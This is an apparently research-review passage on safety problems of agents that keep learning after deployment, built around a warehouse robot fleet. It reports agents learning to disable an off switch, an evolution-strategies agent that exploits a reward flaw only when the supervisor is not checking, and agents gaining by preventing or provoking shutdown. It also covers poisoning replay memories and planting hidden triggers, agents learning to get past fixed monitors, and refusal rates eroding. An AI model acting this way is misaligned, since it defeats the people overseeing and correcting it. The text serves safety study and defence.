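*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, attributes the difference in how agents respond to stops to off-policy learning. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the repaired form of Sarsa, which is on-policy, ignores stops just as Q-learning does. The difference depends on the quantity that a method's updates aim for, and in particular on whether their targets include imposed actions.

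They tested this in a small world where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, for 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The table shows what each method learned in all 100 of its training runs. The rewards leave out the random 10% of cases in which the world reversed the agent's choice.

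| Method | Where it chooses to act | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Repaired Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Evolution strategies try altered policies and keep the changes that earn more reward, which produced an agent that behaved well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its failures make the flaw obvious. This is a good argument when someone is watching for failures and can fix the reward, but it is less reassuring for a robot that will keep attempting the forbidden action until an intervention comes too late.

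In a second test, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not.

Even for Q-learning, the outcome depends on how the company logs the intervention. Suppose the robot is outside and chooses to carry a box, but a person brings the robot back. If the memory stores the executed action, "return", the value of carrying stays at 1. If it stores the intended action, "carry", with a reward of 0, carrying appears to fail half the time, so its value falls to 0.5 and the robot stays inside.

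Storing the intended action is sometimes right. In another test world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it learned from the executed moves and did not account for the loss of control. A warehouse robot should learn to avoid damaging its own steering, so the company should record both the intended and executed actions and choose which to train on based on why they differ.

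### Other ways to lose the guarantee

**Multi-step returns** make the learning target depend on the human stops again. A two-step return for going outside adds the rewards of both recorded steps, which gives 1 when the robot carries a box and 0 when a person stops it. The average is 0.5, so Q-learning now makes the same choice as Sarsa. The learner can avoid this by ending the return just before the person takes control and using a value estimate for the rest.

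The assumption of a separate entry for each situation and action does not hold for **neural networks**. If people stop every rainy trip, the memory contains no completed rainy trips, and the network has to extrapolate from dry ones, with the same risk of overestimation as for the untried sharp turn.

Whether a penalty for being stopped changes the robot's behavior can depend on which action the company assigns it to. Suppose each stop carries a penalty of 1. If the company assigns it to the forced return, it doesn't affect the value Q-learning gives the trip, because carrying a box is still the best action outside. If the company assigns it to the decision to go outside, the trip is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot stays in.

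A stop that ends the episode with no further reward also gives the agent an incentive to interfere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that an agent gains by preventing such a stop if it expects a positive future return, and by provoking one if it expects a negative return. For example, a robot that loses 0.01 reward per step and expects to spend 50 steps on a job it will fail can avoid losing 0.5 by getting someone to switch it off.

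One proposed solution is to hide the stop from the agent. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated agent that people stopped during training learned to walk to the stop button, disable it and return to its rewarding position. Under the proposed fix, pressing the button moves the agent in the real world, while its inputs continue to show it in its old position. An agent with a replay memory would then store events that never happened. Those records would need labels, and they would only be as good as the simulation that produced them.

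When there are several learners, one agent can also learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to this case and finds that removing interrupted records can work under certain assumptions. Removal fails if it deletes every record of some situation, because the remaining data then misrepresent the world.

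### When rescues make mistakes look valuable

Q-learning values a state by the best action available there. This lets it disregard stops, but can also make it overvalue risky actions when people rescue the robot. Suppose a careful approach to the charger succeeds 90% of the time. A fast approach takes the robot close to a shelf, where its own steering succeeds 20% of the time and an employee's always succeeds. The best action near the shelf is the employee's steering, so Q-learning gives the fast approach a value of 1, higher than the careful approach's 0.9.

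This value is correct if the robot can learn to steer as the employee does. If it can't, perhaps because the employee saw a gap that the robot's camera missed, the robot will choose the fast approach and fail four times out of five when nobody is there to help.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present HIL-SERL, a system built on RLPD. It stores human corrections in both the demonstration memory and the ordinary one, and the robot's own actions only in the ordinary one. The system learned most of its tasks, such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard, in one to two and a half hours. Its policies succeeded in 100% of tests, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation learning. From their experience, the researchers advise operators to keep corrections short and specific, because long takeovers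 that end in success inflate the value estimates and can destabilise training.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how inflated HIL-SERL's value estimates were on five robot tasks. During the faulty stretches before a rescue, the estimates exceeded the actual discounted return by 0.019 to 0.114. These returns included the benefit of the rescue, so the estimates were probably even further above what the robot could have earned alone.

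Their method, PACT, looks for the mistake that led to each rescue. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete. If its estimate drops noticeably before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch and lowers its targets:

corrected target = ordinary target − ω × max(Q(s,robot) − Q(s,person), 0)

The two Q-values are for the robot's action and the person's action at the moment of takeover. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the intervention shows that the critic overestimates the robot's action relative to the person's by at least 0.2. The weight ω is about 0.05 at the start of the marked stretch and 1 at its end, so the targets fall by about 0.01 at the start and 0.2 at the end. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's action.

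| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

On one task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the value correction, so the correction seems to help. But PACT's estimates fell below the actual returns by 0.042 to 0.152. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as right in direction but not precise in value. They also note that the progress estimate can be misleading when a task is repetitive or requires the robot to undo a step before going on.

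Training on human recoveries can make a critic's value estimates more accurate instead of inflating them. *ROVE* (2026) compared two critics on a recorded attempt by a humanoid robot to wipe writing off a board. The critic trained without human experience overrated moments when the board was only partly clean, while the one trained with it followed the real progress more closely. This is a single example, but it makes sense because people's recoveries show how much work remains after a partial failure. A company that deletes recoveries to avoid overestimation therefore loses useful information.

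### Four ways to treat an intervention

| Treatment | What the learner does | Incentive for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Never sees the interrupted attempt | Favour behaviour whose failures end in a stop |
| Label | Sees the attempt and who was in control | None from the label alone, but an agent that can observe it may behave differently under supervision |
| Penalise | Lowers the value of the actions before the intervention | Avoid the mistake, or avoid being noticed |
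| Learn as demonstration | Copies the person's actions or learns their values | Act like the person, and possibly seek situations that lead to a rescue |

Dropping interrupted attempts is riskiest when people step in to prevent accidents. Suppose 70 of 100 fast trips succeed, with a reward of 1, and an operator stops the other 30 just before a collision that would have given a reward of −1. Without the operator, a fast trip would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the company drops the stopped trips, the average reward in the remaining records is 1. Jackson and colleagues describe how discarding tool calls hid failures in the same way at Cursor.

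Penalizing a robot for an intervention requires identifying the action that caused it. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined real interventions and found that the robot's latest action was about as close to the best one when a person intervened as when no one did. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps, so a penalty on the last action alone would often miss the original mistake. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. The robot acts ten times a second, so this covers at most one second, which may be too short if the operator waited to see whether the robot would recover.

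Learning from the person's actions speeds up early training but can hold the agent back later. On a cable-routing task, *ReF-HIL* reached 90% success after about 70 minutes, while a version that kept penalising the robot for departing from human-like actions reached 45%. Each version had only one run. *ReF-HIL* lets the robot choose freely among actions close to those people have taken and pulls it back only when it strays further. On a gear-assembly task, success rose from 95% to 100% without even this limit.

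*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) trains the policy to imitate either the stored action or its own, whichever has the higher estimated value. This lets the robot surpass the person teaching it, but it relies on value estimates that rescues may have inflated. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward and the person's actions as direct examples.

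The published gains are hard to compare because results for the older method, HIL-SERL, vary widely. It succeeded every time in its developers' tests, 58.0% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests, and at most 16.7% of the time on any task in *ReF-HIL*. The tasks and robots differed, and the teams probably differed in their skill at running HIL-SERL.

The warehouse should probably label every intervention and have the operator record a reason. A stop for rain or the end of a shift should not lower the value of the robot's work, but a stop to prevent a collision should lower the value of the approach that made it necessary. The company can also use the employee's steering as a demonstration for training. This labeling depends on operators giving accurate reasons, which they may not have time to do in an emergency.

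### False rewards and planted records

A person who can write to the memory can influence the policy without editing the robot's code. They can change the rewards on real records or add records of events that never happened. Faulty sensors can also introduce false rewards and events, but someone acting deliberately can choose the records that most affect the policy.

The number of false records needed depends on how much genuine data covers the same action. Suppose a robot can dock at two chargers, with true values of 0.3 and 0.5. If false records show a reward of 1 for the worse charger, they have to make up more than 2/7 of its records, or about 29%, before the robot prefers it. With 10,000 genuine records, that takes more than 4,000 false ones. With ten genuine records, five false ones are enough, even in a memory of a million transitions. Bootstrapping then carries the false value back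 to the steps that lead to that charger.

As with a sensor error, the learner may draw a false record many times before it leaves the memory. Sampling human interventions more heavily can make this much worse. If half of each batch comes from 5,000 human corrections and half from a million ordinary records, the learner draws each correction 200 times as often as an ordinary record, so a forged correction has far more influence than a forged record of an ordinary docking attempt.

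Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) showed in *TrojDRL* that altering as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough to plant a hidden trigger in agents that played Atari games. The agents played normally until the trigger appeared and then misbehaved. They learned with actor-critic methods that keep no long-term replay memory, so the result shows that reinforcement learning is vulnerable, but not how much a replay memory adds to that vulnerability.

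By contrast, the misleading comments that Tan and colleagues' agent withstood were not designed to plant a hidden behaviour, so tolerating widespread bad feedback is poor evidence that an agent can withstand a small, targeted attack.

### Defences and their limits

**Provenance checks** establish where a record came from. Each robot can sign its records cryptographically, and the memory can reject any that lack a valid signature or name a checkpoint that was not running at the time. Interventions need the same protection. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that a stop might require a digitally signed message, so that only authorised people can trigger it. The company could also require a signature before adding a record to the store of human corrections. But a signature shows only who sent a record, and a disgruntled employee or a robot with a faulty sensor can produce false records with valid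 signatures.

**Limits per source** reduce how far one robot or person can shift the agent's estimates. If no robot may supply more than 1% of the records for an action, a single compromised robot can raise the estimate for the worse charger from 0.3 to at most 0.307. Such limits are hard to apply to rare situations, which only two or three robots may have experienced. They also protect products with public users less, because one person may control many accounts.

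**Quarantine** keeps new records out of training until they pass a check. The company can train one copy of the agent with the new batch and another without it, then compare their behaviour. This should reveal large changes, but it increases staleness and may miss a trigger that no test case contains. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, adds that an attacker could supply harmful examples one at a time, which would be harder to detect than a complete dataset filtered all at once. The essay reports no measurements, but the concern applies to any system that checks small batches separately, so the company should also examine each source's records over weeks.

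Robust estimates limit the influence of extreme values. If four robots each report an average return of 0.3 for an action and a fifth reports 1, the mean is 0.44, but the median is still 0.3. The median works as long as most sources are honest, but it doesn't distinguish false reports from rare events. If the fifth robot's report reflects a real collision, using the median discards the most important record in the set. A person should therefore review extreme reports before the learner discounts them.

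If the company discovers tampering after training, it has to restore a clean memory along with an earlier checkpoint. If it restores only the checkpoint, the agent will learn the same false lesson again when it replays the tampered memory.

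## Why behaviour becomes harder to predict

The company can't tell from a release test how a learning robot will behave six months later, even if nobody tampers with the memory and every reward is accurate. A frozen robot's choices depend on its parameters and observations. If the robot keeps learning, its choices also depend on its experience since release, the order in which the learner sampled that experience, and the update rule.

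### Two robots that start out identical

Suppose two robots leave the factory with the same parameters and learn separately. On each trip, a robot chooses between two routes. Route A succeeds 70% of the time, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the route's true value is 0.7. Route B has a known value of 0.5. Both robots start with an estimate of 0.6 for A, always take the route with the higher estimate, and use a learning rate of 0.5. Each trip is a single step, so the learning target is the reward.

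In a release test, both robots choose A every time. On their first real trip, one succeeds and the other fails.

| Event | Lucky robot's estimate for A | Unlucky robot's estimate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First trip | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First replay of that trip | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Second replay | 0.95 | 0.075 |

The unlucky robot now prefers B. Without exploration, it never tries A again, so it never gets the success that would correct its estimate of A, and it earns 0.2 less per trip than it could.

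In this example, the failure alone determined the robot's choice, and the replays did not change it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the choice would depend on the replays. The failure would lower the estimate for A to 0.54, still above B's, so the robot would try A again. If it replayed the failure once before the next trip, the estimate would fall to 0.486, below B's, and the robot would stop trying A.

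The order of sampling can matter just as much, even when the parameters, records and update rule are the same. Suppose the lucky robot has not replayed anything yet and fails on its second trip, which lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. Its memory now holds one success and one failure. If the learner replays the success first, the estimate rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.35, and the robot switches to B. If the learner replays the failure first, the estimate falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6, and the robot stays with A.

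Nobody can predict which robot will give up on A, but the company can predict that about 30% of a large fleet will do so after one trip. If the robots shared one memory and one policy, and the learning rate were small, chance differences between their trips would average out, but any remaining error would affect every robot at once. Occasional exploration would let an unlucky robot recover, but exploratory trips can fail, and a company may have good reason to forbid them near people.

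### The policy selects its own data

Every record in the unlucky robot's memory is accurate, but its policy has stopped producing records of A for it to learn from. Mnih and colleagues described the same feedback loop in their Atari agent, whose policy influenced the data it was trained on.

A recommendation system can also change the people it learns from. Suppose a video service recommends cookery or football to a user who at first clicks on each subject half the time. Each recommendation raises the user's chance of clicking on that subject by one percentage point and lowers the chance for the other by one. An early click on cookery leads the system to recommend more cookery. After 20 such recommendations, the user clicks on cookery 70% of the time and on football 30% of the time. If the early click had been on football, the same user could have come to prefer football.

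In both cases the system's estimates can be correct. An engineer who compares predicted clicks with actual clicks will find nothing wrong, because the system has helped to make its predictions true. The records don't show what the user would have come to like if the system had recommended other things.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish two versions of this loop in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). In the passive version, users or other parts of the environment respond to what the system did. In the active version, the system picks its own next input, as an assistant does when it decides which tool to call. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect both versions to be harder to predict than learning from a fixed stream of data.

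### Old records with late effects

A large memory delays the effect of new experience, as Zhang and Sutton's formula showed. If a single robot acts every ten seconds and makes one update per step from 32 transitions drawn at random from a full memory of one million, the learner takes about 3.6 days on average to first draw a new transition.

A record can also have no effect for months and then become important, because its target includes another estimate, which can change. Suppose that in January the robot goes through a side door into an empty room. It receives no reward and estimates the room's value at 0, so the record has no effect. In March the company installs a fast charger in the room. The robot enters by the main entrance and learns that being in the room is worth 0.8. From then on, each replay of the January record has a target of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the usual route is worth 0.5,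 the robot will start heading for the side door, which it has not used since January and someone may have blocked since.

An engineer who searches only the latest records for the cause of a change in behaviour will miss part of it, because the learner also trains on older records. The policy can also keep changing after the robot is taken out of service, as long as the learner keeps drawing from the memory.

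### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testers should study how a learning system's behaviour develops over time. They sort systems by what adapts after release.

| Level | What adapts | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats every query separately |
| In-context | The text the model currently has in view | One session | A chatbot that follows a correction for the rest of a chat |
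| Storage-based | An external store that the system reads | Across sessions | An assistant with saved notes |
| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters | Across sessions | A robot that learns from a replay memory |

The robot belongs in the last row because it doesn't read its replay memory when it acts. The paper mainly covers systems that adapt continuously and on their own. It leaves out new versions that a developer releases deliberately, so a robot that receives a tested checkpoint every week is a borderline case.

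A system in state z that receives input x draws its output from a distribution p(· | z, x). The state includes parameters, memories and earlier inputs. Every update to a learning system can change z, which never changes in a frozen system, and so can change the response to an input that testers have already tried.

The state is too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile of what the system can do (capabilities) and what it tends to do (propensities). For the warehouse robot, docking in a tight space is a capability and passing close to people is a propensity. They accept that no profile predicts everything. A single memorised password or a new permission can change what a system does without changing its general traits.

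They list five ways in which a profile can go wrong:

- **Guardrail degradation:** safety behaviour wears away.
- **Propensity cross-contamination:** a change in one tendency alters an unrelated one. In one case, rewarding a model for a nerdy personality made it mention goblins more often.
- **Unbalanced specialisation:** the system improves in one field and gets worse in others.
- **Cross-domain transfer:** training in one skill improves another, which is a problem if the other skill is dangerous.
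- **Capability degradation:** performance falls after many turns or sessions.

Either ordinary use or an attacker who chooses the system's experiences can cause any of these failures. The supporting examples come mostly from long conversations and one-off training runs. The paper argues only that the same failures are plausible in systems that update their parameters during use.

Its proposal has two parts. The first is a trajectory sandbox, in which testers let many copies of a system learn through long simulated deployments. They can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they switch learning off and measure the profile. The measurements show which behaviours the system can reach and how often. In the two-robot example, testers would see that 30% of copies abandon route A after one trip.

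The recorded paths then serve as training data for a predictive monitor, a separate model that forecasts a system's later profile from its present state and upcoming inputs. Once the unlucky robot's estimate had fallen to 0.3, a monitor with access to that estimate could predict the robot's future choices with near certainty. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such monitors to attach a confidence level to each forecast and to raise an alarm when a system becomes less predictable. As a precedent, they cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

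### Why the forecasts may fail

A monitor needs similar starting states to lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system, a small gap between two states grows exponentially:

gap after t updates = initial gap × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast nearby states separate. If the gap between them doubles every 100 updates, a measurement error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 1,000 updates. Measuring the state a thousand times more accurately then extends the useful forecast by only another 1,000 updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work that found chaos even in very simple reinforcement learning settings where the learner and environment affect each other.

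Forecasts can also fail without chaos. Two robots that both value route B at 0.5 are almost identical if one values route A at 0.501 and the other values it at 0.499. But the first takes A and the second takes B, so they collect different records.

Behaviour is also hard to predict because a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. The video service can settle into showing nearly all cookery or nearly all football. If every simulated user in the sandbox clicks on cookery first, testers will never see the football outcome. Randomness can help a system leave an attractor, but users who reward its current behaviour can make leaving harder.

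Both obstacles are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of diverging runs shows that a system is sensitive to small differences, and one unexpected outcome can reveal another attractor. But a thousand runs without a failure don't show that the next run will succeed, especially if an attacker is trying to cause a failure.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to build more predictable learners. Developers could limit how much a system adapts before someone re-examines it, or add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. They could also choose the system's built-in drives carefully. Curiosity leads a system to explore new situations but makes it more sensitive, while a drive to avoid surprise makes it more stable but may keep it repeating bad behaviour. Finally, they could use contractive update rules, which bring different states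 closer together.

A contractive update rule guarantees that the two robots' estimates move closer together only if they learn from the same records. If robots with estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 both learn from the same success, their estimates become 0.9 and 0.65, and the gap halves. After five shared records it would be under 0.02. But one robot takes route A and the other takes route B, so they don't share records, and their behaviour diverges.

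The paper calls these obstacles avoidable, but its evidence does not fully support that claim. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether developers can build general-purpose learners without these obstacles, and recommends experiments on today's systems to find out.

Researchers in traditional online learning test a system after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this is impractical for a general-purpose assistant, which has too many tasks, and too many versions if it learns separately for each user. Their argument is convincing for assistants but weaker for a warehouse fleet with one shared policy and one main job, where regular testing is much more practical.

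### Changed goals and safeguards that no longer come last

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong about agents built on language models. It discusses these agents' behaviour as well as their goals, and describes three ways their goals could change after release.

The simplest reason is that developers lose control of the training data. They can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), gives a similar hypothetical example in which most people who object when a coding assistant refuses a request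 have a legitimate reason. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction could therefore learn to give in to objections, including those from the few people who mean harm.

Another route is value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian does something similar. An agent might do this when its goals conflict, and persistent memory would carry its conclusion into later sessions. The LessWrong post acknowledges that several researchers doubt agents will reflect on their goals in this way. Finally, agents that share memories or parameter updates could pass values to one another.

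The essay's other main concern is the loss of what it calls the last-mover advantage. Developers now apply safety measures at the end of training, so no later training can undo them. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, that later learning could undo them. Auditors would struggle to recreate months of real experience in a test. Removing dangerous information from the original training data would protect less, because the agent could learn it later. A fixed monitor could also lose its value if the agent saw the monitor's scores for its outputs, because learning from them would train the agent to get past the monitor.

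The authors worry most about updates that people can't read and that can take an agent arbitrarily far from its tested version. They worry less about limited updates stored as text, and they suggest applying each update only after a monitor has approved the output it is based on. They also see benefits, since readable memories would give monitors more to inspect and developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared.

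Only some of this applies to a Q-learning robot. Value systematisation does not, because the robot has no statement of its values to reflect on. Its developers do lose control over its data and the final say over its behaviour, and a shared memory spreads habits across a fleet by design.

The UK AI Security Institute covers learning during deployment in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a wider survey of oversight. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. They conclude that the properties of AI systems that oversight now depends on are likely to erode unless developers act. The institute's blog post *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems.

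In a summary of the report, Taylor explains that current systems store memories as text, which people can read, but future systems might store them as lists of numbers or keep updating their parameters between sessions. The report recommends keeping memory in text where possible and keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident. It also recommends that developers forecast whether the properties behind a safety argument will last, so that the argument doesn't stop being valid without anyone noticing. A robot that learns values has never had readable memories of this kind, so its company already faces the problem the report warns about and depends more heavily on logs.

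### What experiments have measured

The essays and the UK report offer arguments and expert judgement. Experiments on language-model agents provide measurements, but most test the effects of saved text rather than parameter updates.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both. For parameter updates, they tracked two 7-billion-parameter models over 200 steps of self-training, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from its attempts. Every ten steps they measured how often the models responded safely to harmful requests, and this rate tended to fall, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

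Saved text had a larger effect in a different test. A coding agent with fixed parameters at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then summarised its experience of ordinary programming tasks and read those summaries before each new request, and its refusal rate fell to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

The same researchers simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This is the reverse of the two-robot example, because one lucky reward established a bad habit. Each measurement used only ten test queries, so the timing is more informative than the exact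 rates. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another way behaviour can suddenly collapse, in which small losses of alignment accumulate until they cross a threshold.

Harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models tested and did not return to its original level in any of them. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful web tasks.

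| Model | Before | With lessons from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control is strong evidence that the content of the lessons caused the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the fact that nearly all the lessons described how to complete a task and none described when to decline. Adding records of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. Part of the increase in unsafe behaviour also came from the agents becoming more competent. In household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases occurred because the lessons fixed formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from finishing.

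*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared agents that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with paired agents that could not. The revising agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents, but they failed safety checks in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the fixed agents failed none. The safety result overstates the typical risk because the researchers searched for task sequences in which only the revising agent failed. Across all the task versions they tried, the revising agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents in 833 (24%). These rates are a better estimate, but they still come from a search for failures.

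Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that read one model's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from revised instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from revised tools, where the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless. This supports the UK report's preference for readable memory. A change in a robot's parameters would be even harder to find by reading.

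### How far the results carry over to replay

None of these experiments trained a value-learning agent from a replay memory. Shao and colleagues' self-training came closest because it changed parameters, but the models learned from tasks they generated themselves instead of from deployed experience. In the other tests, the influence came from saved text or tools, which people can delete.

The mechanism behind the self-training result probably does carry over. A robot's caution and its skills depend on the same parameters, so learning one can disturb the other. Suppose the robot learned before release to slow down near people, and then works mostly night shifts in empty aisles. Driving fast earns reward in thousands of its new records, and the network may learn to drive fast near people too. Replay can protect against this, as it did for old tasks in CLEAR, but only if the memory still contains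 encounters with people. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that replay methods were designed to preserve task performance, not safety behaviour.

An effect like the one Zhao and colleagues found is also likely here, because a memory full of completed jobs contains little about when to stop. A value learner has one advantage, because a penalty for a near miss would lower its estimate of the value of driving fast. But the robot has to have the near miss first, and someone or something has to record it.

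The percentages don't apply to a replay-based robot, because docking has no close equivalent to refusing a harmful request and nobody can tell a Q-network to treat its experience as a reference. The experiments still give the company good reason to check for side effects on safety after harmless training, but they don't show how often such a robot would have them.

### Frozen agents can become unsafe too

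Freezing a policy fixes the robot's response to each observation, but the result of that response can still change. Suppose a robot starts braking one metre before a crossing. With new brakes it stops in 0.8 metres, but two years later the worn brakes need 1.2 metres, and the same command leaves the robot in the path of traffic. The release test is no longer valid in this case too, even though the policy's parameters haven't changed.

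Behdin and colleagues' rusting pendulum and Vitchutripop and colleagues' walking robot with a frozen policy both showed this kind of decline. The Oxford Martin essay gives the example of a coding assistant frozen in January, which has no information about a library released in March and repeats a mistake however often its users correct it. The essay presents this mainly as a loss of usefulness, but an assistant that keeps recommending a library after someone has found a security hole in it is also a hazard.

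Still, a frozen agent is easier to investigate. Engineers can run the same policy with the worn brakes, reproduce the failure and look for similar ones. With a learning agent, both the policy and the world may have changed. Running a frozen copy under the same conditions, as Das and colleagues did, helps separate the two causes.

Learning also doesn't guarantee that the robot will adapt safely. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a tension between adapting and preserving constraints in lifelong robot learning. The robot could learn to brake earlier as its brakes wear, but only if its reward penalises overshooting, and it would probably have to overshoot first.

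## Testing, approving and reversing each update

A robot can be unsafe whether or not it keeps learning, so the company needs to check each update before it reaches the whole fleet and be able to undo bad ones. Every check delays useful learning, so the company has to weigh slower adaptation against the harm a bad update could do.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the robots run a fixed checkpoint while a learner trains a separate copy on the shared memory. The copy then goes through five steps.

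1. **Test offline.** Engineers run the copy in simulation and on stored cases, including the protected ones. Behdin and colleagues also suggest disturbing the rewards and observations on purpose during development, to see how the learner adapts.
2. **Run in shadow.** The copy receives live observations and logs the actions it would take, while the current checkpoint keeps control. Engineers review the cases in which the two disagree.
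3. **Release to a few.** The company loads the copy onto a random 5% of the robots.
4. **Compare.** It measures both groups over the same days, so that a busy week affects both.
5. **Expand or withdraw.** If the copy does well enough, the company extends it to a quarter of the fleet and then to the rest. If not, the 5% go back to the old checkpoint.

| Method | Time before experience changes behaviour | Checks before the change takes effect |
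|---|---|---|
| Update the live agent | Seconds to minutes | None, apart from fixed limits on actions |
| Train a copy and test it automatically | Hours (about five for Cursor's Composer) | Simulation and stored cases |
| Train a copy and release it in stages | Days to weeks | Simulation, stored cases and a comparison in real use |

Suppose each of the 1,000 robots docks 30 times a day. An update that lowers the success rate from 95% to 85% would cause 3,000 extra failures a day if every robot received it at once, but only 150 if 50 robots received it.

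Now suppose charger 4, which handles 600 of the day's 30,000 docking attempts, breaks. A fleet that learns live might stop using it within two hours, after about 50 failures. With a staged release that takes five days, the robots would fail 3,000 times. But an operator who knows about the fault can remove charger 4 from the list of permitted chargers in a minute. The company should handle known faults this way and keep staged releases for changes that nobody can write down as a rule.

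The comparison in step 4 can be misleading when the two groups affect each other. If the new checkpoint sends robots to charge earlier, the other robots find the chargers occupied and do worse, which makes the update look better than it is. Lyft avoided this problem by switching the change it was testing on and off for its whole market, and the company could do the same with the new checkpoint in whole warehouses.

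### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Before any robot runs the new policy, the company can estimate its results from actions that the old policy took. This is called off-policy evaluation. It weights each logged action by the same ratio that the replay method CLEAR uses in training:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.1 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.5, each logged use of that action counts five times. The table shows this weighting for 1,000 logged dockings in which the robot chose between a steep and a shallow approach.

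| Approach | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Records | Successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Shallow | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 900 | 540 | 300 |

The old policy succeeded in 62% of these dockings. The weighted successes add up to 700, so the estimate for the new policy is 70%. The estimate is correct if the steep approach works 80% of the time and the shallow one 60%.

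The estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 fresh trials, because it relies heavily on 100 records. The 1,000 records are about as informative as 360 fresh ones, according to the formula given earlier for old language-model answers.

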